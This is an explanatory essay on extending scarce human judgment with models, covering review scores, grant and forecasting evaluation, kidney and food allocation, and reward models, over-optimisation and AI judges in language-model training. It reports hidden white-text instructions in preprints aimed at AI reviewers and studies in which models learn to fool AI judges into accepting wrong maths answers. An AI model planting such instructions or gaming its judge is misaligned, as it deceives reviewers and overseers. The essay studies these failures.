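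They applied it to reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, where contribution predicted the overall score much better than soundness or presentation did. They then replaced each reviewer's overall score with the score the common rule gave for that reviewer's marks. Under a simplified model of how the conference selects papers, this would have changed nearly 16% of decisions.

Those changes are not necessarily corrections. A reviewer may give a low overall score because of a problem that none of the three criteria covers, such as an experiment that somebody has already published. The guarantee covers only how reviewers combine their marks, so if they misjudge a paper's soundness, the method will carry the mistake into the overall score. The method is therefore better suited to finding reviews that deserve a second look than to overruling them.

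### Agreement with experts or with later outcomes

A forecasting contest on business ventures shows how different the two can be. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked people and AI models to predict which of 30 technology projects then raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise the most. The projects had launched after the models' training data ended, and their results weren't yet known, so the models couldn't have remembered the answers.

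Each of 19 models compared every pair of 30 projects twice, with the order reversed the second time. The 346 managers collectively made the same comparisons, and three investors with business-school training each ranked all the projects. The models, managers and investors all used the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words.

| Forecaster | Correlation with money raised | Pairs in the right order |
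|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 79% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| Managers combined | 0.19 | 56% |
| Worst investor | 0.04 | 52% |

Gemini's lead over the managers is far too large to be due to chance. Its lead over the best investor is less certain (p = 0.063). Gemini was the best of 19 models, so some of its lead is probably luck, though several other models also scored above 0.60. Combining people's rankings with the models' rankings did not beat the best model alone.

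If an organisation had used the worst investor as its evaluator, a model that copied her perfectly would have had no drift, but it would have been almost unable to pick successful projects. The organisation would also have rejected Gemini for disagreeing with her. So when outcomes are available, organisers should use them to test the evaluators as well as the models.

Research funders can rarely do this, because research may take decades to prove useful, whereas Kickstarter projects finish raising money within weeks. Money raised also measures popularity, as donations did in Gitcoin's forecasting contest. Thelwall and colleagues add that judging proposals by their results would be unfair to researchers whose good ideas failed for reasons outside their control, such as a vaccine's unexpected side effects.

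Funders also don't see what rejected projects would have achieved. Some already choose at random among proposals that pass a quality threshold. If they recorded the models' and reviewers' scores for these proposals, they could later check which scores better predicted the funded projects' results. Because the choice was random, reviewers' preferences wouldn't have decided which of these proposals got the money.

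### How applicants adapt

Applicants who know that a model will read their work can tailor it to the model. In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei reported finding 17 preprints from 14 academic institutions with hidden instructions telling AI reviewers to give positive reviews. The instructions were in white text or tiny fonts that a human reader would miss, but a program that extracts the text from a PDF may pass them to the model.

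Csaszar and colleagues used the same trick to catch cheating. They put invisible text in the project summaries telling language models to use certain words. Those words would then expose participants who had pasted a summary into a chatbot. Funders could remove hidden text by converting each page to an image and reading only what is visible, but applicants could still write in a style that models rate highly.

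Chen, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Better Ideas*, found some evidence that using AI to develop a proposal has this effect. They collected 70 one-page research proposals from student teams, and about half the teams had worked with AI. Human reviewers gave both groups an average of 3.61 out of 5, while GPT-4.1 gave the AI-assisted proposals an average of 3.90 and the others 3.76. GPT-4.1 gave an overall score of at least 4 to 94% of the AI-assisted proposals and 76% of the others, so a funder using that cut-off would have favoured teams that used AI.

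The evidence is inconclusive. The two groups mostly worked on different research questions, and the difference between GPT-4.1's preference and the human reviewers' could be due to chance (p = 0.059). But Chen and colleagues cite evidence from Panickssery and colleagues (2024) that language models can recognise their own text and rate it more favourably.

GPT-4.1's scores were also typically closer to the human average than an individual reviewer's, with an average error of 0.48 points against 0.57. But it was worse at ranking proposals, with a correlation of 0.42 against 0.58. A funder that checked only the size of the errors would conclude that the model was better than a reviewer, even though funding depends on the ranking.

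To find such preferences, a funder can test whether a feature of the writing affects the model's scores more than it affects experts' scores. *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* does this for the length, readability and complexity of abstracts. If both the model and the experts give longer abstracts higher scores, length may be correlated with better research, but if only the model does, applicants can raise their scores by padding their abstracts. The funder would have to repeat the test with new human scores in each round, because applicants will keep looking for features that raise the model's scores.

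Thelwall and colleagues suggest that funders might let AI decide alone for very small grants, or where they would otherwise draw lots. Even a weak model should pick somewhat better proposals than a lottery at first. But this advantage may not last, because applicants could rewrite their proposals to score higher with the model, which wouldn't help them in a lottery.

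## Kidneys, donated food and housing: models of moral preferences

People asked whether a donated kidney should go to a 30-year-old who drank heavily or a 70-year-old who didn't will mostly answer according to what they value, and expert training doesn't settle the question. That makes ordinary members of the public plausible evaluators, but nobody can correct their answers by looking up the facts. No later event will show who should have received the kidney either, whereas a research funder can at least hope to learn eventually which projects deserved the money.

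### Breaking ties between kidney patients

Someone who needs a kidney may have a relative who is willing to donate but isn't compatible. In a kidney exchange, two such pairs can trade, so that each donor gives to the other pair's patient. Cycles of three or four pairs also work. Surgeons operate on everyone in a cycle at the same time, so that no donor can back out once their own patient has a kidney. Exchanges in several countries use algorithms to find the combination of cycles that helps the most patients. Often several combinations help the same number, and the standard algorithm's choice among them then depends on factors unrelated to the patients, such as details of the software.

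In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues used the public's judgments to break these ties. They first asked 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk which patient attributes an allocation policy should and should not consider. Age came up most often (80 for, 10 against), followed by health habits such as drinking (53 to 5), general health (44 to 9) and whether the patient had dependents (18 to 5). The question had mentioned age as an example, which probably raised the count for age.

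The researchers gave each of the top three attributes two possible values, which makes eight kinds of patient and 28 pairs. Another 289 people judged all 28 pairs. They took seven minutes on average, or about 15 seconds per pair. A Bradley–Terry model turned their 8,092 answers into scores:

| Age | Drinking before diagnosis | Other health problems | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | One drink a month | None | 1.000 |
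| 30 | One drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.236 |
| 30 | Five drinks a day | None | 0.103 |
| 70 | One drink a month | None | 0.070 |
| 30 | Five drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.036 |
| 70 | One drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.024 |
| 70 | Five drinks a day | None | 0.011 |
| 70 | Five drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.003 |

The adapted algorithm first finds the largest number of patients who can receive a kidney, without using the scores. It then looks for the combination with the highest total score among those that help that many patients.

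Freedman and colleagues simulated five years of daily matching 20 times. The standard algorithm found a match for about 62% of patients of every kind. The adapted algorithm matched about the same share overall, but matched patients in the top row of the table nearly twice as often as those in the bottom row. Nearly all of the change was among pairs that are hard to match, such as those in which the patient has blood type O and can take a kidney only from a type O donor.

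### What the limit on ties protects

As with the software projects, Bradley–Terry scores don't show how much more people value one patient than another. The top score in the table is more than twice the other seven combined, so an algorithm that maximised the total score would treat one healthy 30-year-old as worth more than 14 other people, two from each of the other seven profiles. The participants never said this, because no question asked them to weigh one patient against several. Freedman and colleagues give this as their reason for using the scores only to break ties.

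With this limit, even a wildly wrong score can't reduce the number of transplants the algorithm plans on a given day. An error in the scores also has little effect unless it changes the order of the patients. When the researchers replaced the scores with evenly spaced numbers from 1 down to 0.993, in the same order, the simulation gave almost the same results. In the Deep Funding trial, by contrast, a different formula could move tens of thousands of dollars.

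But the limit doesn't protect any particular patient. A 70-year-old with blood type O may lose one tie after another, and if the participants were too harsh on drinkers, that prejudice decides every tie involving a drinker. An exchange could reduce this effect by breaking ties with a lottery that gives the preferred patients better odds.

Freedman and colleagues do not recommend their weights for real use. They would want patients, donors and surgeons to take part, with medical advice on questions such as the prognosis for skin cancer in remission. Real exchanges already give some patients priority. According to the paper, a committee often sets those weights in an ad hoc way that outsiders can't follow, so a survey has to improve on the committee's method rather than on a system without values.

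### Personal models that vote on food deliveries

Freedman and colleagues pooled everyone's answers into one set of scores. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) had instead proposed fitting a separate model to each person and combining the models' predictions by voting. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues tried this in *WeBuildAI* (2019) with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as shelters and food pantries. Staff dispatchers choose which organisation receives each donation, and one dispatcher sometimes handles more than 100 donations in a day. They often chose for convenience, and 20% of the organisations got 70% of the donations.

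The project began with 23 participants, drawn from the charity's staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations, and 15 of them completed all the individual sessions over a year. Each participant compared 40 to 50 random pairs of possible recipients, described by eight factors that included travel time, the local poverty rate and the number of weeks since the last donation. The researchers used these answers to train a model of how much weight the participant gave each factor. Participants also wrote their own scoring rules, and many then answered another 50 to 100 questions to retrain the model. Finally, they saw the trained model and their own scoring rules side by side and chose one to vote for them.

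For each donation, every model ranks all the possible recipients, and the Borda rule combines the rankings. With four candidates, first place earns 3 points, second place 2, third place 1 and last place nothing. Suppose a volunteer's model cares mostly about distance and a pantry director's mostly about poverty:

| Candidate | Volunteer's model | Director's model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby shelter | 3 | 0 | 3 |
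| Church pantry | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After-school club | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Distant pantry in a poor area | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The church pantry wins, although neither model ranked it first. Similarly, the real system's top 12 recommendations often didn't include any group's first choice.

The result can also depend on candidates that have no chance of winning. Suppose three models rank A first, B second and C third, while two models rank B first, C second and A third. B wins by 7 points to 6. Without C, A wins by 3 to 2. So whoever decides which organisations are eligible has some influence over which of the others gets the food.

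All but one participant thought some groups should have more votes than others. On average they gave the charity's staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Since only three staff members took part, each of their models had about 15 votes out of 100. Buterin would give the most weight to the lists that best match a jury, but here the number of votes a model has doesn't depend on how well it predicts its owner's answers.

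### How well the models did

Fourteen participants answered 50 new questions as a test. Based on the figures in *WeBuildAI*, the learned models matched their answers 83% of the time on average, and the handwritten rules 78%. Individual learned models ranged from 56% to 94%. The 2017 paper, which mentions the same project, reports an early result of roughly 90%, a little higher than the final average.

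When the researchers tested the system on past donations, it distributed food more equitably than the dispatchers had, without making deliveries less efficient. But the dispatchers had often chosen what was convenient, so almost any rule based partly on need might have done the same. To show that the participants' values made the difference, Lee and colleagues would have had to compare the vote with a simple formula, such as one that favours poor areas within a short drive.

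The participants liked the process. They said that having control over the algorithm made it fair and improved their opinion of the charity. Some called the voting democratic, although the researchers had avoided that word. Nearly all were glad that the system only makes recommendations and a dispatcher still decides. One staff member pointed out that a computer will never know that a certain organisation loves peaches and makes pies with them.

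The participants had volunteered for the study, and the people who eat the food were not among them. The charity had no contact details for those people, and the researchers thought those people knew too little about deliveries to judge the trade-offs, so staff at the recipient organisations represented them. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests the same kind of vote for AI systems that combine models from many contributors, but its researchers assembled and ran their systems centrally.

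### Which answers show what a person values?

Ten of the 15 participants chose their learned model. One of the other five, the director of a shelter and food pantry, kept his own rule even though it matched only 76% of his test answers and the learned model matched 90%. He thought policy should follow from principles and didn't trust his case-by-case answers.

A member of the charity's staff had the opposite experience. Comparing pairs reminded her of daily operations, so she focused on travel time, while writing a rule led her to favour poor areas. She liked the rule as an ideal but kept the learned model because she thought travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice.

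The accuracy test can't show which of them was right, because it treats the comparisons as the person's real view. If someone thinks his quick answers are mistaken, a model that disagrees with some of them may be the better one.

### Asking the same person again

A person's comparisons can also change from one day to the next. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to choose between kidney patients in ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs. Six of these appeared in every session, with the patients and their attributes reordered to make the repeated pairs harder to recognise.

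In the larger of the two studies, 52 people answered enough questions to be included. They gave their usual answer more than 99% of the time on three easy pairs, but only 86% to 88% of the time on three pairs that divided the group. At that rate, two randomly chosen answers from the same person to the same hard question will match only about 80% of the time.

Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause. People took longer, on average, when they departed from their usual answer (11 to 14 seconds, compared with 9 to 10). They also changed their answers more often when a model of their priorities gave the two patients similar scores. They may have been indifferent, in which case it is reasonable to choose one patient today and the other tomorrow. But the choice still matters to the patients, and a model that always picks the one with the slightly higher score turns a near-tie into a fixed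 rule.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' choices over all possible pairs of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs. Part of the disagreement comes from fitting each model to only 60 answers, since even models of an imaginary person who always followed one rule agreed on only 89%. Models of different people agreed on 73%. The small gap between 80% and 73% understates how consistent people are, because the models used to compare different people were fitted to all of each person's sessions and so were less noisy.

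This is a problem for active learning too, because uncertainty sampling would often select the pairs on which people's answers waver. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) concludes that researchers should consider how much they expect people's answers to vary before using active learning.

Pooling many people's answers removes much of the random variation, but it doesn't help when the public is evenly divided. On one of the hard pairs, 53% of all answers favoured the first patient and 47% the second.

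### Reasoning that a score leaves out

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public about similar choices. Ten used thresholds or other rules that don't fit a simple weighted sum. One cared whether a patient had dependents, but not whether there were one or two. Others counted time on the waiting list only once it approached the point at which patients on dialysis often die, or counted children only if they were young.

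A linear model gives every additional dependent the same weight. If it learns from the first participant that one dependent is worth five years of life expectancy, it will treat three dependents as worth 15 years, although she would treat them as worth five.

Some rules don't fit any scoring system. One participant put years of life gained first, but looked at dependents if the years were close. Suppose "close" means less than five years apart, and three patients need a kidney:

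- Ann would gain 20 years and has no dependents.
- Bob would gain 16 years and has one.
- Cat would gain 12 years and has two.

Bob beats Ann and Cat beats Bob, because the years are close and the winner has more dependents. But Ann beats Cat, because eight years is not close. No set of scores can reproduce these three choices. Kitch and Shah prove that a linear model can do little better than random guessing for some kinds of preference. Their own method allows for thresholds and for criteria that affect each other, so it would capture the participant who ignores a second dependent. But it still gives each patient a single score, so it couldn't represent the cycle among Ann, Bob and Cat either.

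The damage may be modest in practice. Boerstler and colleagues' more flexible models reproduced about 90% of people's answers, and the linear models at the food charity matched 83%. Keswani and colleagues' main objection is instead that people will not trust a model that reaches their verdicts through different reasoning. One participant worried that AI systems "don't have my thought process".

Four of the 20 people interviewed reversed an opinion while explaining it, and six were unsure of some of their judgments. A survey that takes 15 seconds per pair gives people little opportunity to change their minds or express doubt.

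### Ranking homeless households

In these kidney and food studies, researchers fitted small models to people's answers. A quicker approach would be to ask a language model who should come first. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on housing for homeless people in St. Louis.

They first gave eight language models ten pairs of households from an earlier experiment with 458 members of the public. One household in each pair would get long-term transitional housing and the other a place in an emergency shelter. When the models saw only each household's predicted risk of becoming homeless again, seven of the eight favoured the lower-risk household. When they saw only the households' details, they favoured the more vulnerable household in some pairs and the less vulnerable one in others. People in the earlier experiment had shown similar patterns, consistently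 favouring one kind of household when they saw only the predictions but not when they saw only the details.

The second test used confidential questionnaires from 1,584 households. Pokharel and colleagues had to run it on their own computers, so they used two small models from 2024, Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek 7B. Each model compared about 40% of all possible pairs, and the researchers turned its answers into a ranking. They then repeated the whole procedure. The table gives the correlation between each model's two rankings:

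| Group | Households | Llama | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 325 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Families | 698 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Young people | 561 | 0.20 | 0.03 |

Each household took part in well over 100 comparisons, so the models' answers must have contained very little consistent judgment. Their rankings also had almost no correlation with the scoring systems used in St. Louis (−0.20 to 0.22).

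These models are far weaker than today's, so the figures are a poor guide to what a current model would do. Their instructions also didn't mention that the city puts the most vulnerable first. A stronger model with the city's policy in its instructions would probably do much better. The agreement with the public is more interesting, because it came from larger models whose choices still didn't match the policy. A community may have settled on "most vulnerable first" after years of argument, while a member of the public, or a model that resembles one, may prefer to help whoever will benefit most.

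The caseworkers who assign housing are a third possible standard. In pairs of single adults where only one received intensive help, the main questionnaire score ranked that person higher 69% of the time, and Llama did so about 62% of the time. For families and young people, neither the scores nor the models did much better than chance. Caseworkers have to consider which housing is available, so this doesn't show that they ignore vulnerability. But an organisation that wanted to measure a model's drift here would first have to decide whether the evaluator is the public, the caseworker or the committee that adopted the scores.

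### Consistency or accountability?

Supporters argue that fitted models apply people's values more consistently than people do. A model with fixed weights always gives two patients with the same attributes the same score, while Boerstler and colleagues' participants often contradicted themselves on the hard pairs. Some of Keswani and colleagues' participants also hoped that AI would be more impartial than they were, for example because being parents made them favour patients with children. At the food charity, building the models helped expose inconsistencies in how staff made decisions.

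But consistency is only valuable if the model has learned the right thing. Two sessions with the same person can produce models that disagree on a fifth of all pairs, and an organisation that surveys her only once will apply whichever model it gets. Pooling the answers of hundreds of people, as in the kidney study, greatly reduces this problem but doesn't make the answers better informed.

Critics say such a model makes permanent people's hasty answers to descriptions that lack detail. The 2017 voting paper acknowledges that people who answered its online dilemmas may have been poorly informed or thought only briefly. The objection is weaker against the food charity's models, because participants knew the work, revised their views over several sessions and could reject a model that misrepresented them. This process took a year with a few dozen people at most, so it would be hard to repeat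 for a whole country's kidney policy.

The critics also complain that nobody is left to give reasons. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020), which examines an algorithm that assigns students to schools, argues that adding up individual preferences is not enough for democratic control. In the kidney survey, for example, a participant who thought that doctors should draw lots, or that drinking shouldn't count, still had to pick one of the two patients, and the model recorded the choice as a preference.

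A simple model can at least show which attribute decided a case. The food charity's software highlights the factors that favour each recommendation and shows how each group's models ranked it. But a patient who loses a tie because he used to drink will want to know why drinking should count, and the fact that 289 strangers online preferred someone else doesn't explain that. A hospital committee could give him a reason if it had examined the weights and adopted them as its own policy.

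One of the 20 people Keswani and colleagues interviewed liked the idea of following a computer's answer because they wouldn't have to feel guilty. The critics fear this, since someone who feels no guilt may also feel no need to explain the decision. Most of those interviewed wanted significant human oversight, and several wanted a person to make the final decision. That would keep somebody responsible but bring back some of the inconsistency. If the charity's dispatchers can overrule the vote whenever they like, for example, they may go back to choosing the nearest pantry.

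Researchers could test the claim about consistency more directly by taking a random sample of the pairs that people had judged quickly, giving the same people full information and time to discuss them, and asking again. If the considered judgments matched the model more often than they matched the quick answers, the model would have removed some noise. If they matched the quick answers more often, the model would have lost part of what those people cared about.

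## Language model training: reward models learned from human comparisons

The kidney and food studies used models to rank existing patients and charities. Companies that train language models fit a reward model to human comparisons, then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model allocates reinforcement instead of money. When an answer gets a high score, training makes similar answers more likely. This is the most widely used way of extending a limited number of human judgments. The reward model's mistakes matter much more here than they would in ranking a fixed list, because training steers the language model toward answers that the reward model overrates.

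### From backflips to InstructGPT

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had people watch pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or a video game and pick the better clip in each pair. A reward model learned to predict their choices while a program learned to act in ways that the reward model scored highly. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the program did, with 700 comparisons for each robotics task and 5,500 for each Atari game. With 900 comparisons, a simulated robot learned in under an hour to do backflips, which would be hard to specify in a formula.

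*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used the method for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts. Each ranking contained 6 to 36 pairs, for a total of between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. But pairs from the same prompt overlap heavily, and when the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. The number of prompts is therefore a better guide than the number of comparisons to how much the model could learn.

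For each pair, training minimises

−ln P(preferred answer beats the other)

where P is the Bradley–Terry probability. The loss is 0.11 if the reward model gives the preferred answer a 90% chance of winning, and 2.3 if it gives that answer a 10% chance.

Two contractors agreed on about 73% of pairs. Reward models predicted 72% of the choices made by contractors whose comparisons they had learned from and 70% of those made by other contractors. By the same calculation as for Deep Funding's jurors, no model could have predicted more than about 84% of choices.

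Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) had called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same people who trained it, because the model may have learned their quirks. Ouyang and colleagues therefore also asked people who had supplied no training data, and found similar preferences. But these people were hired through the same companies, so they may have shared some of the quirks.

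### When the true score falls

Suppose people usually prefer longer answers because they contain more information, and the reward model learns to score longer answers higher. This does little harm on ordinary answers. But a language model trained to maximise that score may write longer and longer answers, well past the point where people find the extra length useful. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

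Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quickly overoptimisation happens. Asking people to judge enough answers would have been very expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of answers instead. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of those labels and used the rest for testing. They then optimised answers against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

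They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores gradually change the language model itself. The researchers measured the amount of optimisation by KL divergence, which is zero if the answers are as likely as they were under the starting model, and grows as they become less typical of it. For best-of-n selection it is ln n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold model's score follows these curves:

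best-of-n selection: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

The coefficient α reflects how much optimisation helps at first, and β reflects how quickly the proxy's errors offset that gain. Both depend on the optimisation method and the proxy. Scores are in standard deviations above the starting model's average score.

As an example of the first curve, suppose α is 0.8 and β is 0.2. Gao and colleagues found that the proxy's score rises roughly linearly with d, so suppose it is 0.9d.

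| Answers to choose from | d | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 1.07 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.71 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 2.19 | 0.76 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 2.58 | 0.65 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 2.85 | 0.53 |

The true score peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2, which means choosing from about 150 answers. Someone who could see only the proxy score would keep adding answers, and choosing from 60,000 would give a lower true score than choosing from 10. In reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1).

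Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train a language model directly on the comparisons, so developers can't avoid overoptimization by leaving out the reward model.

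Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from answers unlike any in the training comparisons, where what the proxy has learned no longer holds. Random error in the proxy isn't enough to explain it. If the proxy score is the true score plus an independent error that varies just as much, and both follow a bell curve, then on average half of any increase in the proxy score is real. More selection would then improve the answers by less than the proxy score rises, but it would never make them worse.

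One example from the experiment is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Given 10 answers, a small proxy picked "A sponge". Given 100, it picked one about a tornado, which the gold model scored much lower than the sponge. Given 30,000, it picked one about potholes, which the gold model scored slightly higher than the sponge. Most people would surely prefer the sponge, so the gold model makes errors too. The experiment measures the proxy's drift from the gold model, but not any further gap between the gold model and people's judgments.

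### How much optimisation the data can support

In the 2022 experiments, larger proxies and more comparisons both reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. The public file from Deep Funding's 2025 trial has 628 comparisons, which may help explain why models trained on repository features generalised poorly.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the best attainable improvement depends on the number of comparisons, M, and the KL divergence allowed, K. It grows roughly as

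√min(ln M, K)

If K is much larger than ln M, the extra optimisation can't help and may do harm, and if K is much smaller, some of the information in the comparisons goes unused.

They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the best true score. A curve in ln M fitted about as well for the smallest proxies, so the exact shape is uncertain, but returns diminish quickly either way. Taken literally, the formula implies that 500 times as many comparisons would raise the attainable improvement by only 40%.

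A reward model's performance on a fixed set of comparisons doesn't reliably predict how well it will work in training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, those with higher scores on the leading benchmark tended to produce worse language models. *RewardBench 2* (2025) introduced a harder benchmark, but some reward models that did well on it and in best-of-n selection still did worse in reinforcement learning, because they had either started from a different model than the one being trained or learned from different kinds of prompts. *CriticHack* (2026) reports a similar problem in robotics, where an evaluation hid a reward model's errors on the cases that training then amplified.

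### AI judges

Developers increasingly use a language model as the judge, without training it on human comparisons for the task. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a small model answered school maths problems, judged its own answers, and was trained on those judgments. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by preventing the model from reasoning at length. The gap between the share accepted and the share correct can't exceed the share of wrong answers. It was only about 9 to 13 percentage points when the model could reason step by step and got most problems right.

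Asking the judge to recompute the answer didn't help much, and the judge still accepted 72% of wrong answers. It accepted only 1% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the one it was judging. Having a Deep Funding juror answer before she sees the AI's recommendation is the same precaution. The precaution works best where answers either match or don't, as in maths. A judge that commits to giving a project a 3% share still has to decide whether 4% is close enough.

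Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models against eight different judges on the same kind of maths problems. The table shows what happened to the smaller one, with 0.5 billion parameters, after 150 training steps with judges from one family:

| Size of judge | Answers it accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
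| 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

The largest of these judges accepted one answer in which the other model correctly worked out that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but then added them up to 31 instead of 41.

When Wang rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval, the larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, improved by about 5 percentage points, but the smaller one showed no clear gain. The judge therefore very likely caused the fall to 9%, though it may not explain why the smaller model failed to improve. A larger judge from the same family was harder to fool, but size predicted this poorly across families. Judges from three families, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters, came to accept between 37% and 85% of the kinds of wrong answers they had at first rejected.

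These models are far smaller than today's leading ones, so the percentages won't apply to the leading ones. But the leading models also work on problems where their answers are often wrong and hard to check, and Zhou's bound allows the largest gap on such problems.

### A slow overseer and a fast imitator

Some questions are too hard for a person to judge even once. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed iterated amplification, which builds up a careful overseer from a person and several copies of a model:

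1. The person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives those to copies of the model, and combines their answers.
2. The developers train the model to give the combined answer directly. This step is distillation.
3. The person repeats the process with the improved model, which can now help with harder questions.

A second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers, which saves her time. This takes much less data than learning the whole task. In five toy problems, such as finding the shortest route through a network, amplification used tens of thousands of examples of splitting questions, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. Amplification learned almost as quickly as ordinary training but took about twice as much computation per question. A hand-written program that always split questions correctly stood in for the person,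 so the experiment doesn't show whether people could split real problems correctly.

Errors can build up because each round copies the last. Suppose every question splits into three, one wrong sub-answer makes the whole answer wrong, and distillation adds a 1% chance of error each round. If the errors are independent, the error rate is 1% after the first round, 4% after the second, 12% after the third and 33% after the fourth.

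The overseer can prevent this if she catches and corrects enough of the wrong sub-answers. In this example she has to catch more than two-thirds, because each question depends on three others. If she catches 80%, the error rate levels off at about 2.5%. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which the person, with the model's help, also inspects the model whenever it changes. This should stop some mistakes from reaching the next round, but not those that neither the person nor the model detects.

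Deep Funding already has the start of such a chain, because GG24's jurors could see AI recommendations as they judged. If the organisers train the next model on those verdicts, it may reproduce mistakes from the earlier models that no juror made independently.

### Can a model do better than its labels?

Evaluators may hope that a capable model will learn what they meant and not copy their mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI by training strong models on labels from much weaker ones. They compared the result with the strong model's performance after training on correct labels, and calculated the share of the gap it had recovered:

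(student − weak supervisor) / (strong model with correct labels − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75%, and the strong model with correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models on language tasks when it was trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, which was released four years earlier. It recovered nearly 80% when the researchers also rewarded it for confident predictions, which made it less likely to abandon its own answer when a label was wrong. But the results were particularly poor for predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer, the task closest to predicting a jury's verdicts.

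Later work suggests that organisers should put effort into the labels. *EnsemW2S* (2024) improves the student by combining several weak supervisors. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves limits on the student's performance that depend on the supervisor's accuracy and how well its confidence matches that accuracy. It also reports that too much training makes the student copy the supervisor's errors. Under some assumptions, the student beats its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree.

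That last result can't by itself justify a model that disagrees with its jury, because Burns and colleagues needed the correct answers to count a disagreement as an improvement. Without them, if a model gives a software library 5% and the jurors say 2%, we can't tell whether the model noticed something they missed or is simply wrong. Burns and colleagues also point out that their strong models had read a great deal of human writing, which may have made the right answers unusually easy to bring out. Future models may also imitate human mistakes more easily than GPT-4 imitated a small model's.

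### Choosing among many lists is also optimisation

A funder who picks the best of many submitted lists is doing best-of-n selection, with the jury's sample as the proxy. Suppose honest lists agree with the jury on an average of 70% of all possible questions, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and the organisers score them on 100 jury answers. Chance then moves the scores by about 4.6 points, so only 30% of the winner's apparent lead is real. If chance were the only source of error, inviting more entries would still help.

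Now suppose 1 list in 100 comes from someone who has worked out most of the sampled answers from the leaderboard. It matches 95% of them, but only 60% of the questions outside the sample. On average, the winner will then do about this well:

| Lists submitted | Agreement on the sample | Agreement on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 10 | 80% | 71% |
| 100 | 91% | 65% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 60% |

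As the contest grows, the true result rises a little and then falls, because a larger contest is more likely to include a list that exploits the sample. Gao and colleagues' experiments showed the same pattern. Something similar happened in GG24, where a list that gave almost nothing to 48 projects took first place. Some grant applicants write for a model, which has the same effect when the funder selects from more applications.

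Aouad and colleagues' formula implies that K should increase in step with ln M. For best-of-n selection, K is close to ln n − 1, so a funder who wants to choose from ten times as many candidate lists should collect about ten times as many comparisons. This rule doesn't give the number of comparisons needed for the first ten lists. It also assumes that the people making the comparisons haven't been fooled, and collecting more comparisons won't fix the problem if they have.

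### What the remedies cost

The cheapest remedy is a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. For InstructGPT, the researchers subtracted

β × ln(probability of the answer now / probability under the starting model)

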